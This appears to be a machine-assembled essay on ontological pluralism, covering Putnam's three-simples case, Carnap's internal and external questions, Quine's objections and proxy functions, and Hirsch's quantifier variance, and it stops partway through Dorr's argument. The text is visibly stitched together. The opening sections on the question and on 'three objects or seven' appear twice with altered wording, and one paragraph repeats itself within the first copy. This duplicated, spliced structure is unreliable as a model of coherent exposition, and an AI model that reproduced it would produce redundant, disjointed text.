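# Ontological pluralism: whether two frameworks can both be legitimate when neither reduces to the other

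## What the question asks

Ontology is the study of what exists. Most people who work on it have supposed that there is one correct inventory of the world, even if nobody will ever complete it. Ontological pluralists, in one common sense of the term, hold instead that two ways of sorting the world into things can both be legitimate even when neither reduces to the other. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended a tolerant view of this kind in 1950. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam later defended one too, and philosophers still argue about a small example he invented.

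### Three objects or seven

Putnam imagines a world that contains three simples, a, b and c. A simple is an object with no parts other than itself. How many objects does the world contain?

Suppose there are three simples (objects without parts), a, b and c. A mereological nihilist (mereology is the theory of parts and wholes) thinks that only simples exist, and so counts three objects. A universalist thinks that any simples, however unrelated, together make up a further object, and so counts seven: the simples a, b and c, the pairs a+b, a+c and b+c, and the triple a+b+c.

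Neither the nihilist nor the universalist has miscounted, and a closer look at the world would not help them. Each can calculate the other's answer. Where the nihilist counts n objects, the universalist counts 2ⁿ − 1, because each simple is either part of a given object or not, and the combination that excludes every simple is not an object. With ten simples, the totals are 10 and 1,023.

The universalist and the nihilist disagree about more than how many objects there are. Suppose that a is red all over, b is black all over, and c is also a single colour. The universalist will say that some object is partly red and partly black, namely a+b. The nihilist will deny this. But Marvan (2016) explains in *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics* that the nihilist can instead say that there is a red object and a different object that is black. Both sentences seem to report the same state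 of affairs.

Putnam thought both parties can be right. On his view, we choose how to use the words "object" and "exist", and the world then determines how many objects there are. We cannot ask for the count before choosing. One might reply that the two parties are cutting up a single dough with different cookie cutters. *Putnam, Languages and Worlds* (Raatikainen 2001) retells Putnam's answer, which is to ask what the parts of the dough are. Anyone who lists all seven has already sided with the universalist.

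Others find this hard to accept. The metaphysician Peter van Inwagen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, calls the two descriptions "straightforwardly incompatible" because a world that contains three simples and nothing else does not also contain four other things. The encyclopedia also gives an everyday version of the case, in which Ernie sees three coins in a bag and Maxi insists that the bag holds seven objects. One might try to reconcile them by saying that three objects exist in Ernie's framework and seven in Maxi's. Maxi can accept that, since Ernie's coins are among the seven, but Ernie may well not, because he does not believe in the four extra objects that are supposed to make the claim about Maxi's framework true.

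Raatikainen's own objection is that Putnam confuses languages with theories. A nihilist who adopts the universalist's vocabulary, including a word for "part of", can still use it to deny that every two things have a sum. So the four extra objects come from a postulate rather than from the language, and people can accept or reject that postulate in the same words. This is right about formal languages, but I doubt that it refutes Putnam.

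## What the question asks

Ontology is the study of what exists. Most people who work on it have assumed that there is one correct inventory of the world, even if nobody will ever complete it. Ontological pluralists, in one common sense of the term, hold instead that two ways of sorting the world into things can both be legitimate even though neither reduces to the other. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended a tolerant view of this kind in 1950. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam later defended a similar view and invented a small example that philosophers still argue about.

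### Three objects or seven

Putnam imagines a world that contains three simples, a, b and c. A simple is an object with no parts other than itself. How many objects does the world contain?

Mereology is the theory of parts and wholes. In a world with just three simples (objects without parts), a, b and c, a mereological nihilist counts three objects, because she thinks that only simples exist. A universalist thinks that any simples together make up a further object, however unrelated they are, so she counts seven: the three simples, the pairs a+b, a+c and b+c, and the triple a+b+c.

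Neither the nihilist nor the universalist has miscounted, and looking more closely at the world would not help them. Each can work out the other's answer. If the nihilist counts n objects, the universalist counts 2ⁿ − 1, because each simple is either part of a given object or not, and the combination with no simples is not an object. With ten simples, the nihilist counts 10 objects and the universalist counts 1,023.

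The universalist and the nihilist disagree about more than the number of objects. Suppose that a is red all over, b is black all over, and c is also a single colour. The universalist will say that some object, namely a+b, is partly red and partly black, and the nihilist will deny it. But as Marvan (2016) explains in *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics*, the nihilist has a sentence that serves the same purpose: there is a red object, and there is a different object that is black. Both sentences seem to report the same state of affairs.

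Putnam thought both parties could be right. On his view, we choose how to use the words "object" and "exist", and once we have chosen, the number of objects is no longer up to us. But we cannot ask for that number before choosing. One objection is that the two parties are cutting up a single dough with different cookie cutters. Putnam responded by asking what the parts of the dough are, as Raatikainen (2001) recounts in *Putnam, Languages and Worlds*. Anyone who answers by listing all seven has already sided with the universalist.

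Others find this hard to accept. Peter van Inwagen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, calls the two descriptions "straightforwardly incompatible", at least if the nihilist means that the world contains three simples and nothing else. The encyclopedia also gives an everyday version of the case, in which Ernie sees three coins in a bag and Maxi insists that the bag holds seven objects. One could try to reconcile them by saying that three objects exist in Ernie's framework and seven in Maxi's. Maxi can accept that, since Ernie's coins are among the seven. Ernie may well refuse, because he does not believe in the four extra objects that are supposed to make the claim about Maxi's framework true.

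Raatikainen objects that Putnam confuses languages with theories. A nihilist who adopts the universalist's vocabulary, including a word for "part of", can still use it to deny that every two things have a sum. The four extra objects therefore come from a postulate rather than from the language, and people can accept or reject a postulate in the same words. This is correct about formal languages, but Putnam has a reply. Two people could certainly have a real disagreement about sums in one shared language, but the nihilist and the universalist may not be doing so, since Putnam claimed that they use "exist" differently.

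Another worry is that this toy example may not prove much, because sums look like an optional extra. The universalist accepts everything the nihilist accepts and adds odd items that appear in no scientific law, such as the sum of someone's nose and the Eiffel Tower. Marvan therefore puts more weight on a case from physics that Putnam came to prefer, involving two kinds of particle, neither of which is an optional extension of the other. Physicists can sometimes redescribe a system of fermions (particles such as quarks, no two of which can share a quantum state) as a system of bosons (particles such as photons, which can) without changing any prediction.

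### The terms

A *framework* is a language or system of concepts together with its rules for what counts as a thing and what counts as evidence. For example, if asked how many books a library has, a cataloguer might count titles by checking the catalogue, while a removal firm would count copies by checking the shelves. Their numbers will differ, though both may have counted properly.

A framework's *ontology* is the things and kinds of thing that its users accept as existing. An accountant's ontology of a business includes debts and goodwill. The ontology of a photographer who records its office for the insurers includes desks and printers but not goodwill.

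A *translation* is a rule that turns each sentence of one framework into a sentence of another that is true in exactly the same circumstances. For example, "It is 20 degrees Celsius" becomes "It is 68 degrees Fahrenheit".

To *reduce* one framework to another is to derive its claims from the other's, using definitions or bridge laws, which are principles that link the two vocabularies. Reduction runs in one direction only. For example, a football league table reduces to the match results, because each team's points can be calculated from its results and the rule that a win earns three points and a draw one. The results can't be worked out from the points, since six points might mean two wins, six draws, or a win and three draws.

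Two frameworks are *incommensurable* if they lack a common language into which both translate without loss. Some philosophers deny that any such frameworks exist, so everyday examples are contentious, but a wine taster's vocabulary and a chemist's are a fair candidate. The taster calls a wine "austere" or "closed" while the chemist lists concentrations, and it is far from obvious that any third vocabulary could capture everything in both. Incommensurable frameworks can still be compared. For example, the taster and the chemist may well agree that a bottle has gone off.

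Finally, a framework is *legitimate* if it is not inferior to its rivals as a description of the world. A street map and a contour map of the same valley are both legitimate in this sense, but a map with a bridge in the wrong place is not. Philosophers disagree about what else legitimacy requires. Eklund, in *Carnap, Language Pluralism, and Rationality*, points out that a language by itself is neither correct nor incorrect; only the theories that people state in it are. If a framework were just a stock of words, every framework would therefore be trivially as good as every other. (Eklund does mention a minority view on which a language can be correct because its basic expressions match the structure of the world.) Pluralism is interesting only if the descriptions that people give with the two frameworks are both good and at least seem to compete.

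### Views that resemble pluralism about frameworks

The name "ontological pluralism" is also used for the doctrine that things of different categories exist in different ways. Turner (2018), in *Recent Work on Ontological Pluralism*, separates this doctrine from tolerance towards rival ontologies, which is Carnap's and Putnam's attitude. Spencer's *Ways of Being* gives the example that holes and fictional characters, if they exist at all, do not exist in the sense in which cars do. Turner also supplies a good test for telling the two views apart. Someone who believes in two ways of being and describes only the concrete things has left out the abstract ones, whereas a pluralist about frameworks who describes the three-simples world as the nihilist does has left out nothing.

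Relativism about truth is a different view, on which the same claim can be true relative to one community's standards and false relative to another's. Pluralism about frameworks does not require this. Eklund's examples show how a sentence can be true in one place and false in another just because its words differ in meaning. "Chips" means one thing in London and another in New York, so the same sentence can be true in one city and false in the other, but this implies nothing about the food itself. If we used the word "leg" for tails as well, the sentence "Dogs have five legs" would be true, but dogs would still have four legs.

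Value pluralism is the claim that there are several basic values, such as liberty and equality, with no single value underlying them. A value pluralist can still think that there is exactly one correct inventory of what exists, and someone who accepts several such inventories can think that only happiness matters.

People with different interests describe the same thing differently. A plumber and an estate agent give different descriptions of a house, but nobody finds this puzzling, because each leaves out what the other cares about and the descriptions fit together. Putnam made the stronger claim that even people who want to know exactly the same thing, such as how many objects there are, may have two good ways to answer, and the answers may look contradictory.

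### The dilemma about translation

Take two frameworks that people use for the same part of the world, and ask whether each translates into the other.

If each framework can be translated into the other, then whatever the users of one can truly say, the users of the other can say too. The two then seem to be one theory in two notations, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales. Both can be legitimate, but only in an uninteresting sense, and they don't meet pluralism's condition that neither framework reduces to the other, because each can be derived from the other using definitions.

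Now suppose that the frameworks do not translate into each other. Users of one then assert something for which the other has no equivalent. If the two sets of claims contradict each other, at least one contains a mistake. Otherwise, someone could accept both as a single longer description, and the frameworks seem not to be rivals, because they are about different things or different aspects of things. Marvan makes the same point about the three-simples world, where the nihilist and the universalist would not even appear to conflict if they were describing different portions of reality.

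The striking case would be two frameworks that compete even though neither reduces to the other, and Putnam's views show how hard it is to find one. Marvan separates two doctrines in those views, and neither covers such a case. Putnam's conceptual relativity covers descriptions that look incompatible but can be translated into each other, such as counting three objects or seven in the same world. His conceptual pluralism covers descriptions that are compatible but do not reduce to one another, such as particle physics and everyday talk of tables and chairs.

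There are three ways out.

One response is to deny that translation removes the difference. A translation between the nihilist and the universalist may preserve truth conditions and still turn a world of three things into a world of seven, and perhaps that is enough to make their theories different. Halvorson (2016), in *Quantifier variance without collapse*, proves the two theories equivalent by one formal test, but draws the opposite moral, that a theory need not have a definite number of objects. Apparent translations can also hide a disagreement. Some theories of space-time start from points and define regions as sets of points, while others start from regions and construct points out of them. Each theory can mimic the other mathematically. But suppose Cinderella's carriage turns into a pumpkin at midnight. If time consists of instants, we can ask what the thing is at the instant of midnight.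 The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry observes that this question does not arise if time consists of stretches. Until we know whether it is a real question, we do not know whether the theories are equivalent.

A purely formal match is weaker still. Logicians say that one theory is interpretable in another if we can define its terms in the other's language so that all its theorems become theorems there. Putnam noted that a theory of genetics and a theory of numbers might be interpretable in each other, but nobody would conclude that genes are numbers. So something else has to show that two frameworks share a subject, and it is hard to say what. A neutral third description of the three-simples world could show this, but it would undermine Putnam's point that there is no neutral description. Marvan proposes that we just grasp that the nihilist and the universalist have the same world in view. That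 is plausible for three coins in a bag, but Marvan admits to having no answer for bosons and fermions, which behave so differently.

Another response is to deny that when translation fails, the frameworks must either conflict or be about different subjects. The taster and the chemist can know they have the same bottle in front of them without being able to translate "austere". If pointing, shared samples or shared predictions can fix a common subject, two frameworks might describe the same thing without contradicting each other, and still not combine into anything better than two separate reports. This is the most ambitious kind of pluralism. Its defenders must explain how the subject stays fixed when the concepts differ, and what makes the frameworks rivals at all if both sets of claims can be true.

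The remaining option is to accept one of the dilemma's outcomes. Van Inwagen accepts that the frameworks conflict, so at most one party is right about sums. Others accept that the frameworks are about different things and divide the labour between them. A third option is to accept that intertranslatable frameworks amount to one theory. The philosopher Eli Hirsch in effect does this when he holds that the nihilist and the universalist mean different things by "there is" and are talking past each other. Marvan thinks this need not trouble someone who believes in one true description of the world, because there is still only one such description, even if some passages in it can be worded in more than one way.

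## Carnap's linguistic frameworks and Quine's objections

In the 1940s, Carnap published a theory of meaning that referred to properties, propositions and numbers as well as physical things. Other empiricists, who hold that all substantive knowledge of the world comes from experience, complained that he had started to believe in unobservable abstract objects. Carnap responded with his account of frameworks in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950, reprinted 1983), arguing that scientists can talk about numbers without first establishing that numbers are real.

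### Building a framework

Suppose a community talks about books and fingers but not about numbers. Its members may still use number words, as in "I have ten fingers". For Carnap, they accept numbers as a new kind of entity only when they add to their language the general term "number", which lets them say "Five is a number", and variables that stand for numbers, such as m and n, which let them say "There is an n such that n is greater than five". They also need words such as "odd" and "plus", and rules of deduction. They can then ask whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred, and work out that there is, because 101 is prime.

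Carnap's other main example is the thing language, in which we talk about observable objects and events in space and time. We learn it as children and rarely think of it as a choice, although Carnap thought we could in principle talk only about sense-data, such as patches of colour. The rules of the thing language determine which observations count for or against a claim. We find out whether there is a white piece of paper on a desk by looking. Historians who ask whether King Arthur really lived are asking whether he had a place in space and time that fits with everything else they accept as real.

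Carnap called these *internal* questions, because people ask and answer them within a framework, using its rules. An *external* question is about the whole system of entities, such as whether there really are things or numbers. Realists and idealists have argued for centuries about whether the world of things is real, and Carnap thought they never settled it because they were misusing the word "real". If being real means having a place in the system, it makes no sense to ask whether the system itself is real.

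"Are there numbers?" can also be an internal question, but then the answer is obviously yes. Ebbs (2019), in *Carnap on Analyticity and Existence*, sets out the steps. If the variable m stands only for numbers, then "m is a number" is true of everything m can stand for. So is "m = m", and Carnap therefore allows "m = m" to replace "m is a number". "Five is a number" becomes "Five = Five", which is a truth of logic. It follows that there is an m such that m = m, which means that there are numbers. Carnap remarked that philosophers who write long arguments about the existence of numbers can't have had this question in mind.

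Carnap distinguished three meanings of the question "Are there (really) space-time points?" A physicist who already uses coordinates for such points will immediately answer yes. But someone might instead be asking whether physicists should adopt coordinates, which is a practical question, or whether experience makes coordinates useful, which is a factual question about a matter of degree.

Facts can therefore influence the choice of a framework. Every measurement yields a rational number, so physicists could restrict themselves to rational coordinates without contradicting any observation. But then they couldn't use ordinary geometry, in which the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, an irrational number. Carnap said that if a ball really did escape from a sealed box at a séance, it might be advisable to use four spatial coordinates instead of three.

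### The argument

Carnap's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A question about existence has an answer only if there are rules that determine what would count for or against each answer.
2. Frameworks supply these rules. But a framework's own rules give only a trivial answer to the question whether its entities exist, and that is not the answer philosophers want.
3. The only serious question left is whether to adopt the framework, which is a practical decision about how to talk.
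4. A decision can be wise or foolish, but it can't be true or false.
5. So nobody who adopts a framework thereby says anything true or false about reality.

The demand for rules of evidence is the most contentious part. In its defence, Carnap imagined one philosopher who says that numbers are real entities and another who denies it, and he could think of no evidence that both would regard as relevant. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't prove that they are disagreeing about nothing, because a question might make sense even if nobody knows how to settle it.

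The decision to adopt a framework may also not be purely practical. Carnap agreed that the thing language, which we use to talk about everyday physical objects, works very well, but he took this only as a reason to use the language, not as evidence that the objects are real. But physicists believe in electrons largely because theories that mention electrons work so well, and it is unclear why the success of the thing language shouldn't likewise be evidence for physical objects.

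Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish pluralism. Suppose Ernie counts three coins in the bag and Maxi counts seven objects. Carnap's approach suggests that they should stop arguing about whether sums exist and ask which way of counting suits their purposes. Ernie's is better if they want to pay for parking. The argument leaves open whether it is also better for every other purpose, and whether Ernie and Maxi describe the bag equally well.

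### Quine's objections

The American philosopher W. V. Quine replied the following year. In *On Carnap's Views on Ontology* (Quine 1951), he argued that a theory is committed to the existence of whatever its variables must stand for if the theory is to be true. On this test, anyone who says that there are primes above a hundred is committed to numbers. We cannot identify a theory's commitments just by looking at its nouns, since we can do something for someone's sake without believing in sakes. Carnap broadly accepted the test, but Quine thought that it undermined the contrast between "Are there numbers?" and "Are there black swans?"

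Quine called a question a *category question* if it asks about everything that one style of variable stands for, and a *subclass question* if it asks about only some of those things. If we reserve the letter n for numbers, "Are there numbers?" is a category question. But if we use x for everything, "There is an x such that x is a number" has the same form as "There is an x such that x is a black swan", and both answer subclass questions, even though only the notation has changed. Similarly, someone writing about probability may reserve the letter p for real numbers between 0 and 1, to avoid writing "if x is a real number between 0 and 1" every time.

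Carnap had in mind the deeper separation found in some logical systems, such as Bertrand Russell's theory of types, where putting one style of variable in another's place is often ungrammatical. Quine answered that mathematicians can use set theories with no such separation, and that even the theory of types needs only one style of variable.

Some commentators think Quine misread Carnap. In *Carnap's internal and external questions*, Bird argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. According to Ebbs, Bird thinks Carnap took "Are there numbers?" to have a trivial answer but "Are there physical objects?" to depend on observation. Ebbs replies, rightly it seems, that if a style of variable stands only for physical objects, then "Fido = Fido" proves that there are physical objects just as "Five = Five" proves that there are numbers. Morris (2023), in *Carnap and Quine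 on Ontology and Categories*, also defends Quine's claim that Carnap's external questions are all category questions.

Quine thought Carnap did not need the distinction between categories and subclasses, because he could rely instead on the distinction between *analytic* sentences, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of what their words mean, and *synthetic* sentences, such as "Some bachelors own dogs", whose truth depends on the facts. Carnap could then say that "There are numbers" is analytic and "There are black swans" is synthetic, whatever variables we use. But if x can stand for anything, "Five = Five" proves only that something exists. To conclude that a number exists, Carnap would have to stipulate that "Five is a number" is true. He later called such stipulations meaning postulates, and Ebbs argues that Carnap's approach, in its most general form, depends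 on them.

Quine's main objection was that there is no proper line between the analytic and the synthetic. He could not tell whether "Everything green is extended" was analytic, and he thought the problem lay in the word "analytic". As Broughton (2021) recounts in *Carnapian frameworks*, Carnap drafted a reply that located the problem in "green" instead. People have never decided whether a single point could be green, just as they have never decided whether an animal exactly like a mouse but as big as a cat would count as a mouse. Carnap thought the remedy was to construct languages with explicit rules. Such rules make it clear which sentences count as analytic in a given language, but Quine could still ask why writing a sentence on a list of rules makes it a different kind of truth from a law of physics that scientists are equally unwilling to give up.

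Quine thought that experience tests science as a whole. Observation reports are close to experience, the principles of relativity are further away, and mathematics and ontology are perhaps further still, but these are differences of degree, so accepting numbers is much like accepting electrons. Quine agreed that ontologists choose a convenient scheme, but "only if the same be conceded for every scientific hypothesis".

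If Quine is right, the usefulness of a framework can be a reason to believe in the things its users say exist. A pluralist would then have to show that two frameworks do equally well by the standards scientists use for theories. But as Eklund (2023) points out in *Carnapian Frameworks Revisited*, we can share Quine's doubts about analyticity and still distinguish deciding to speak a language from accepting claims that people make in it. For example, someone can decide to learn Welsh without accepting any claim made in Welsh.

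### Swapping every object

Quine later argued that even the ontology of a single theory is less definite than it looks. *Is Everything a Set?* (Kemp 2017) explains the device Quine used, called a proxy function. It pairs each object with a proxy, usually a different object, and never gives two objects the same proxy. We then reinterpret the whole language so that each name refers to the proxy of its original referent, and each predicate is true of the proxies of the things it was originally true of.

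If the proxy of each integer is that integer plus one, the numeral "4" now refers to five, and "even" is now true of the odd numbers, because each odd number is one more than an even number. "4 is even" is still true because five is odd, and "7 is even" is still false because "7" now refers to eight, which is not odd.

This works for any proxy function f. If F is the set of things that a predicate was true of, and f(F) is the set of their proxies, then a belongs to F exactly when f(a) belongs to f(F). Relations such as "less than" work the same way. Sentences built with words such as "and" and "not" keep their truth values because the simpler sentences in them do. Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep theirs, provided that we now take those words to be about the proxies.

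The same reinterpretation also works for people. A teaching handout, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), pairs each object with the whole world minus that object. "Harry" now refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" is true of whatever remains when we take a tall thing away from the world. Every sentence, including "Harry is tall", keeps its truth value, so speakers would agree and disagree with the same sentences as before. Quine concluded that no evidence could show that "Harry" refers to Harry rather than to the rest of the world, and that what a word refers to is relative to a choice of interpretation. He called this *ontological relativity*.

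Surely, though, the name "Harry" has something to do with the man his friends met when they learned it. Kemp notes that Quine didn't seriously consider whether such causal connections might fix what words refer to. Quine thought that any difference in meaning must show up in how people behave, above all in which sentences they accept. A follower of Quine could add that the swap also reinterprets the word "met", so that "Harry's friends met Harry" remains true. But the objection is that the meeting itself fixes the reference, however we describe it. So the argument will persuade only those who already share Quine's view of meaning.

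Quine's proxy-function argument is also less helpful to pluralists than it might seem. Kemp points out that the total list of objects need not change at all. It may have included both Harry and the rest of the world from the start, in which case we have only changed which words refer to which objects. A function that gives each object its own proxy also can't turn three objects into seven, so it can't take us from the nihilist's count to the universalist's. And because we can use the function to translate between the two interpretations, they look like one theory in two notations.

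In 1976, Quine briefly defended a more radical ontology, containing only sets. Suppose there are two electrons and two boxes, one to the east and one to the west. We would ordinarily count four arrangements, since each electron could be in either box. But the statistics that physicists observe make sense only if "the first is in the east box and the second in the west" and the reverse count as a single arrangement. Quine inferred that physicists should describe the states of regions of space-time instead of individual particles. He then identified each point of space-time with four numbers, three for place and one for time, and each region with a set of such points. Mathematicians can define numbers as sets, so only sets remain. This does not reduce physics to mathematics, because physicists still need predicates such as those for temperature and charge.

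Quine seems to have stopped asserting this conclusion almost at once, though he continued to discuss it. He also still said that there are people, sticks and stones. He held that we can say what exists only from within our best science, and that there is no better standpoint outside it. Donald Davidson later drew on Quine's work on translation to attack the idea of untranslatable conceptual schemes.

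### What is a framework?

Carnap's critics and defenders disagree about what he meant by a framework. Eklund (2013), in *Carnap's Metaontology*, says that a framework is a language or part of one. Carnap's description of frameworks as "linguistic" and his talk of the "thing language" support this reading. Eklund rejects the relativist reading because Carnap never says that claims are true only relative to a framework.

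On Eklund's reading, Carnap thought that philosophers who ask whether there are really numbers are confused. Eklund compares them to people who ask whether the tomato is a fruit. Two people might disagree about whether "The tomato is a fruit" is true in English, or about whether it would be useful to speak a slightly different English in which that sentence had a different truth value. But if they agree about both and still want to know whether, apart from any language, the tomato *really* is a fruit, they are confused in the same way as the philosophers.

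If this is all that Carnap meant, his view looks trivial. Everyone agrees that "There are numbers" would be true in a language in which it meant that everything is identical to itself. We learn nothing about numbers from this, and it doesn't show that "Are there numbers?" is a shallow question when we ask it in our own language. In earlier work, Eklund therefore also credited Carnap with the belief that some languages describe the facts equally well and fully even though different existence sentences are true in them. This belief is a nontrivial form of pluralism about frameworks.

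Broughton denies that Carnap held this belief. On his reading, a framework is a constructed formal language with exact rules of grammar and meaning, and rules for how strongly one sentence supports another. Carnap constantly writes about constructing frameworks and introducing variables, which would be an odd way to talk about English. Carnap also calls some sentences of frameworks analytic, although he denied that the term properly applies to sentences of ordinary languages. If English were a framework, "Which language should we use?" would be an internal question when asked in English, but Carnap thought it was external.

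For Broughton, an external question is one that can't be straightforwardly translated into any such formal language. The philosophers' questions can't be because the philosophers have not said what would count as evidence for an answer. This makes Carnap's distinction far from trivial, since many grammatical English questions can't be translated this way. But it also makes the distinction depend on analyticity, which exposes it to Quine's main objection. Broughton's reading also gives pluralists little help, because it has Carnap defending only his right to use a language that mentions numbers, not claiming that rival languages describe the world equally well.

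Eklund replied that he had never limited frameworks to ordinary languages such as English. He used English examples because they are familiar, and his point applies equally to constructed languages. Two logicians could disagree about the formula "not both p and not-p" in all three of the ways described in the tomato example. Eklund also objected that Broughton's test makes every hopelessly vague question external, whereas Carnap meant a particular kind of philosophical question about existence. But he conceded that Broughton was right to ask where practical questions fit in. We can ask in English which language to use, so such a question is external only in the sense that it assesses a language from the outside.

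After this reply, Broughton and Eklund are closer than they first appeared, since both take frameworks to be languages of some kind and neither thinks Carnap was a relativist. They still disagree about what Carnap needed to dismiss the philosophers' questions. On Broughton's reading, he needed a strict standard for when a question is meaningful. On Eklund's, he needed the claim that rival languages can describe the facts equally well. A pluralist needs that claim too, whatever Carnap believed, and Hirsch has since defended a version of it called quantifier variance.

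## Whether "exists" can have several equally good meanings

Putnam's conceptual relativity holds that the nihilist and the universalist can both be right. In articles from the early 2000s, Hirsch developed it into a doctrine about language, which he named *quantifier variance*. A quantifier is an expression such as "there is" or "everything", which logicians write as ∃ and ∀. Hirsch holds that "there is" could have any of several meanings, and that none of them is best for describing the world.

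This does not mean that we could create tables by changing how we talk. Hirsch and Warren point out in *Quantifier Variance* that people invented the concept of a planet without inventing the planets.

### From use to meaning

Hirsch and Warren start from the idea that words get their meanings from how people use them. An interpreter should therefore be charitable and not take speakers to be saying false things for no reason. Sud and Manley, in a survey also called *Quantifier Variance*, imagine three tribes who speak almost exactly as we do. The first tribe denies that there are tables but says that there are simples arranged table-wise. The second says that there are tables, people, and things made up of tables and people. The third accepts tables and people, but nothing made up of both. If someone from the first tribe says "There are no tables here" while putting her cup down on one, it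 would be uncharitable to conclude that she has bad eyesight. "There is" probably means something different in her language.

For Hirsch and Warren, any expression that plays the right role in inferences is an existential quantifier, including hers. From "Rex is a dog", we can infer "There is a dog". And if a conclusion that does not mention Rex follows from "Rex is a dog", without any other assumptions about Rex, then it also follows from "There is a dog". All three tribes reason this way. So there are many possible languages whose quantifiers differ in meaning, and we cannot translate one quantifier directly into another without interpreting the speakers as saying many false things. Hirsch and Warren call this *modest* variance. Even some philosophers who think ontology is a deep subject accept it.

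Hirsch and Warren call two languages equivalent if, for every sentence of one, the other has a sentence that is true in exactly the same possible circumstances. They claim that equivalent languages describe reality equally well, though one may be more convenient. Adding this claim to modest variance gives *strong* variance.

Let N be a language in which the nihilist's typical claims are true, and U a language in which the universalist's are. If charity requires us to interpret the nihilist as speaking N and the universalist as speaking U, then the nihilist's "There are no chairs" and the universalist's "There are chairs" are both true, and the two don't disagree. They might still argue about which language is better. But "There is a chair" seems to be true in U in exactly the circumstances where "There are simples arranged chairwise" is true in N. If every sentence has a counterpart like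 this, N and U are equivalent, and according to strong variance neither is better.

Ordinary English speakers agree with neither the nihilist nor the universalist. They accept that there are trout and turkeys, but not trout-turkeys, supposed single objects made of part of a trout and part of a turkey. So if the nihilist and the universalist are both speaking English, both are often wrong. But Hirsch thinks this mistake is shallow, since we could all start speaking U tomorrow and describe the world just as well.

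### Three doubts

The argument from charity is stronger for tribes than for philosophers, because the nihilist and the universalist both learned ordinary English and try to change each other's minds. Turner (2009), in *Ontological Pluralism*, notes that metaphysicians will retract what they say about chairs if they come to accept certain theoretical principles. He takes this as evidence that they are all trying to use "there are" in one special sense, to describe the ultimate structure of reality. Hirsch and Warren would interpret philosophers on their own terms only if those philosophers depart drastically from normal usage and refuse to defer to other speakers, and it is unclear how many do.

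Pluralists about frameworks need only claim that the languages are equally good, not that the dispute is verbal. In *Collapse and the Varieties of Quantifier Variance*, Eklund (2021) observes that two people can talk past each other even though one of them speaks a better language, and that they can mean the same thing by "exists" even though another meaning would have served just as well.

A second doubt is that playing the right role in inferences may not be enough to make something a quantifier. Sud and Manley discuss a language in which each sentence means that, according to Bob, things are as the same sentence in English describes. Bob is perfectly logical and has an opinion about everything, but he is completely mad. If he believes in dragons, "There are dragons" is true in this language. "There are" obeys the usual rules, because Bob's reasoning is faultless, but it seems to have little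 to do with existence. This is not a counterexample to strong variance, because Bob's language is not equivalent to English. For example, its speakers can't say whether it is raining, only whether Bob thinks it is.

The case for equal merit therefore depends on equivalence, which can be doubted in two ways. First, having the same truth conditions may not be enough for equal merit. The universalist's claim that something is partly red and partly black may be true in exactly the same circumstances as the nihilist's claim about two objects, but the two sentences seem to differ in meaning. Hirsch and Warren think this difference doesn't matter when we compare languages simply as tools for describing reality. *Quantifier Variance, Intensionality, and Metaphysical Merit* (2015) argues that variantists should not defend this view by claiming that a sentence's content is just the set of possibilities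 in which it is true.

The other is that the languages may not have the same truth conditions after all. In an example adapted from Sud and Manley, some simples make up a table called Tabitha. Someone takes Tabitha apart, and the same simples later make up a different table. Suppose there could have been a world with Tabitha but not the second table, and another with the second table but not Tabitha, although the simples are arranged in exactly the same way in both. "Tabitha exists" is true in only one of these worlds, but nihilists can only describe the simples, so it is hard to see how they could express the difference. Variantists can deny that there are two such possibilities, or say that words like "possible" also vary in meaning between the languages. The first reply makes a doctrine about language depend on a disputed claim about what is possible, and the second extends variance well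 beyond "there is".

If the objection succeeds, N and U are not equivalent, and strong variance does not imply that they are equally good. If it fails, each can be translated into the other, at least sentence by sentence, and they again seem to be one theory in two notations.

### The collapse argument

Some critics think that quantifier variance is inconsistent. In 1982, the logician J. H. Harris showed that if a language contains two quantifiers that both obey the standard rules, they must be equivalent. The universalist's "there is" and the nihilist's would therefore be equivalent in any language where both obeyed those rules. The philosophers Bob Hale and Crispin Wright later used this result against Hirsch, and Rossberg (2008) also argued in *On the Logic of Quantifier Variance* that Hirsch's proposal leads to inconsistency.

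1. ∃ᵤx (x is a chair). The universalist accepts this.
2. a is a chair. We introduce "a" as a name for one of the chairs.
3. ∃ₙx (x is a chair). This follows from line 2, because the nihilist's quantifier also lets us infer "There is an F" from "a is F".

Line 3 does not contain *a*, so it follows from line 1 alone. But the nihilist was supposed to be speaking truly in denying line 3. The same argument works with the two quantifiers swapped, so the two seem not to differ.

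Jared Warren replies that the argument doesn't undermine variance, whether its lines belong to two languages or one. If line 1 is a sentence of U and line 3 is a sentence of N, speakers of N can agree that "a is a chair" is true in U without being committed to saying that a is a chair. Hirsch and Warren compare a language that is just like English except that its speakers call sharks "dogs". "Dogs live in the water" is true in that language, but we can't conclude that dogs live in the water. Read this way, the argument would threaten variance if it were valid, but it is fallacious. If all its lines belong to one language that contains both quantifiers, the argument is valid but harmless, because variantists said only that the quantifiers belong to different languages.

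Eklund thinks this may be too quick. If two meanings are both possible, why shouldn't a single language have a word for each? Sud and Manley suggest an answer. Suppose we start with the nihilist's language and add the universalist's vocabulary, including names such as "a+b". According to the nihilist, these aren't really names, because there is nothing for them to refer to. If we still let people infer "∃ₙx (x is F)" from "a+b is F", we seem to have given ∃ₙ the universalist's meaning. If ∃ₙ keeps its old meaning, we should expect the inference to fail for the new names. So one language can contain both meanings, but its two quantifiers won't both obey the standard rules for every name.

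This reply seems right. As Halvorson remarks, variance is not a precise thesis of logic, so we should not expect formal logic to refute it easily.

### Dorr's version

Cian Dorr agrees that simple versions of the argument are ineffective, but offers a better one in *Pinning Down the Meanings of Quantifiers* (2015). He compares the meanings of the two quantifiers from within our own language, without deriving a sentence of one language from a sentence of another.

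The meaning of a predicate is a property, such as being a chair, and the meaning of a sentence is a proposition. We can treat the meaning of "there is" as a function that turns properties into propositions. In English, it turns the property of being a chair into the proposition that there is a chair. One property can entail another, as being square entails being rectangular. For any proposition p, there is also the property of being such that p. If snow is white, then everything has the property of being such that snow is white.

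Let Q be the meaning of a quantifier. Dorr's versions of the two standard rules are:

- *Introduction*: for every property F, F entails being such that Q(F).
- *Elimination*: for every property F and proposition p, if F entails being such that p, then Q(F) entails p.

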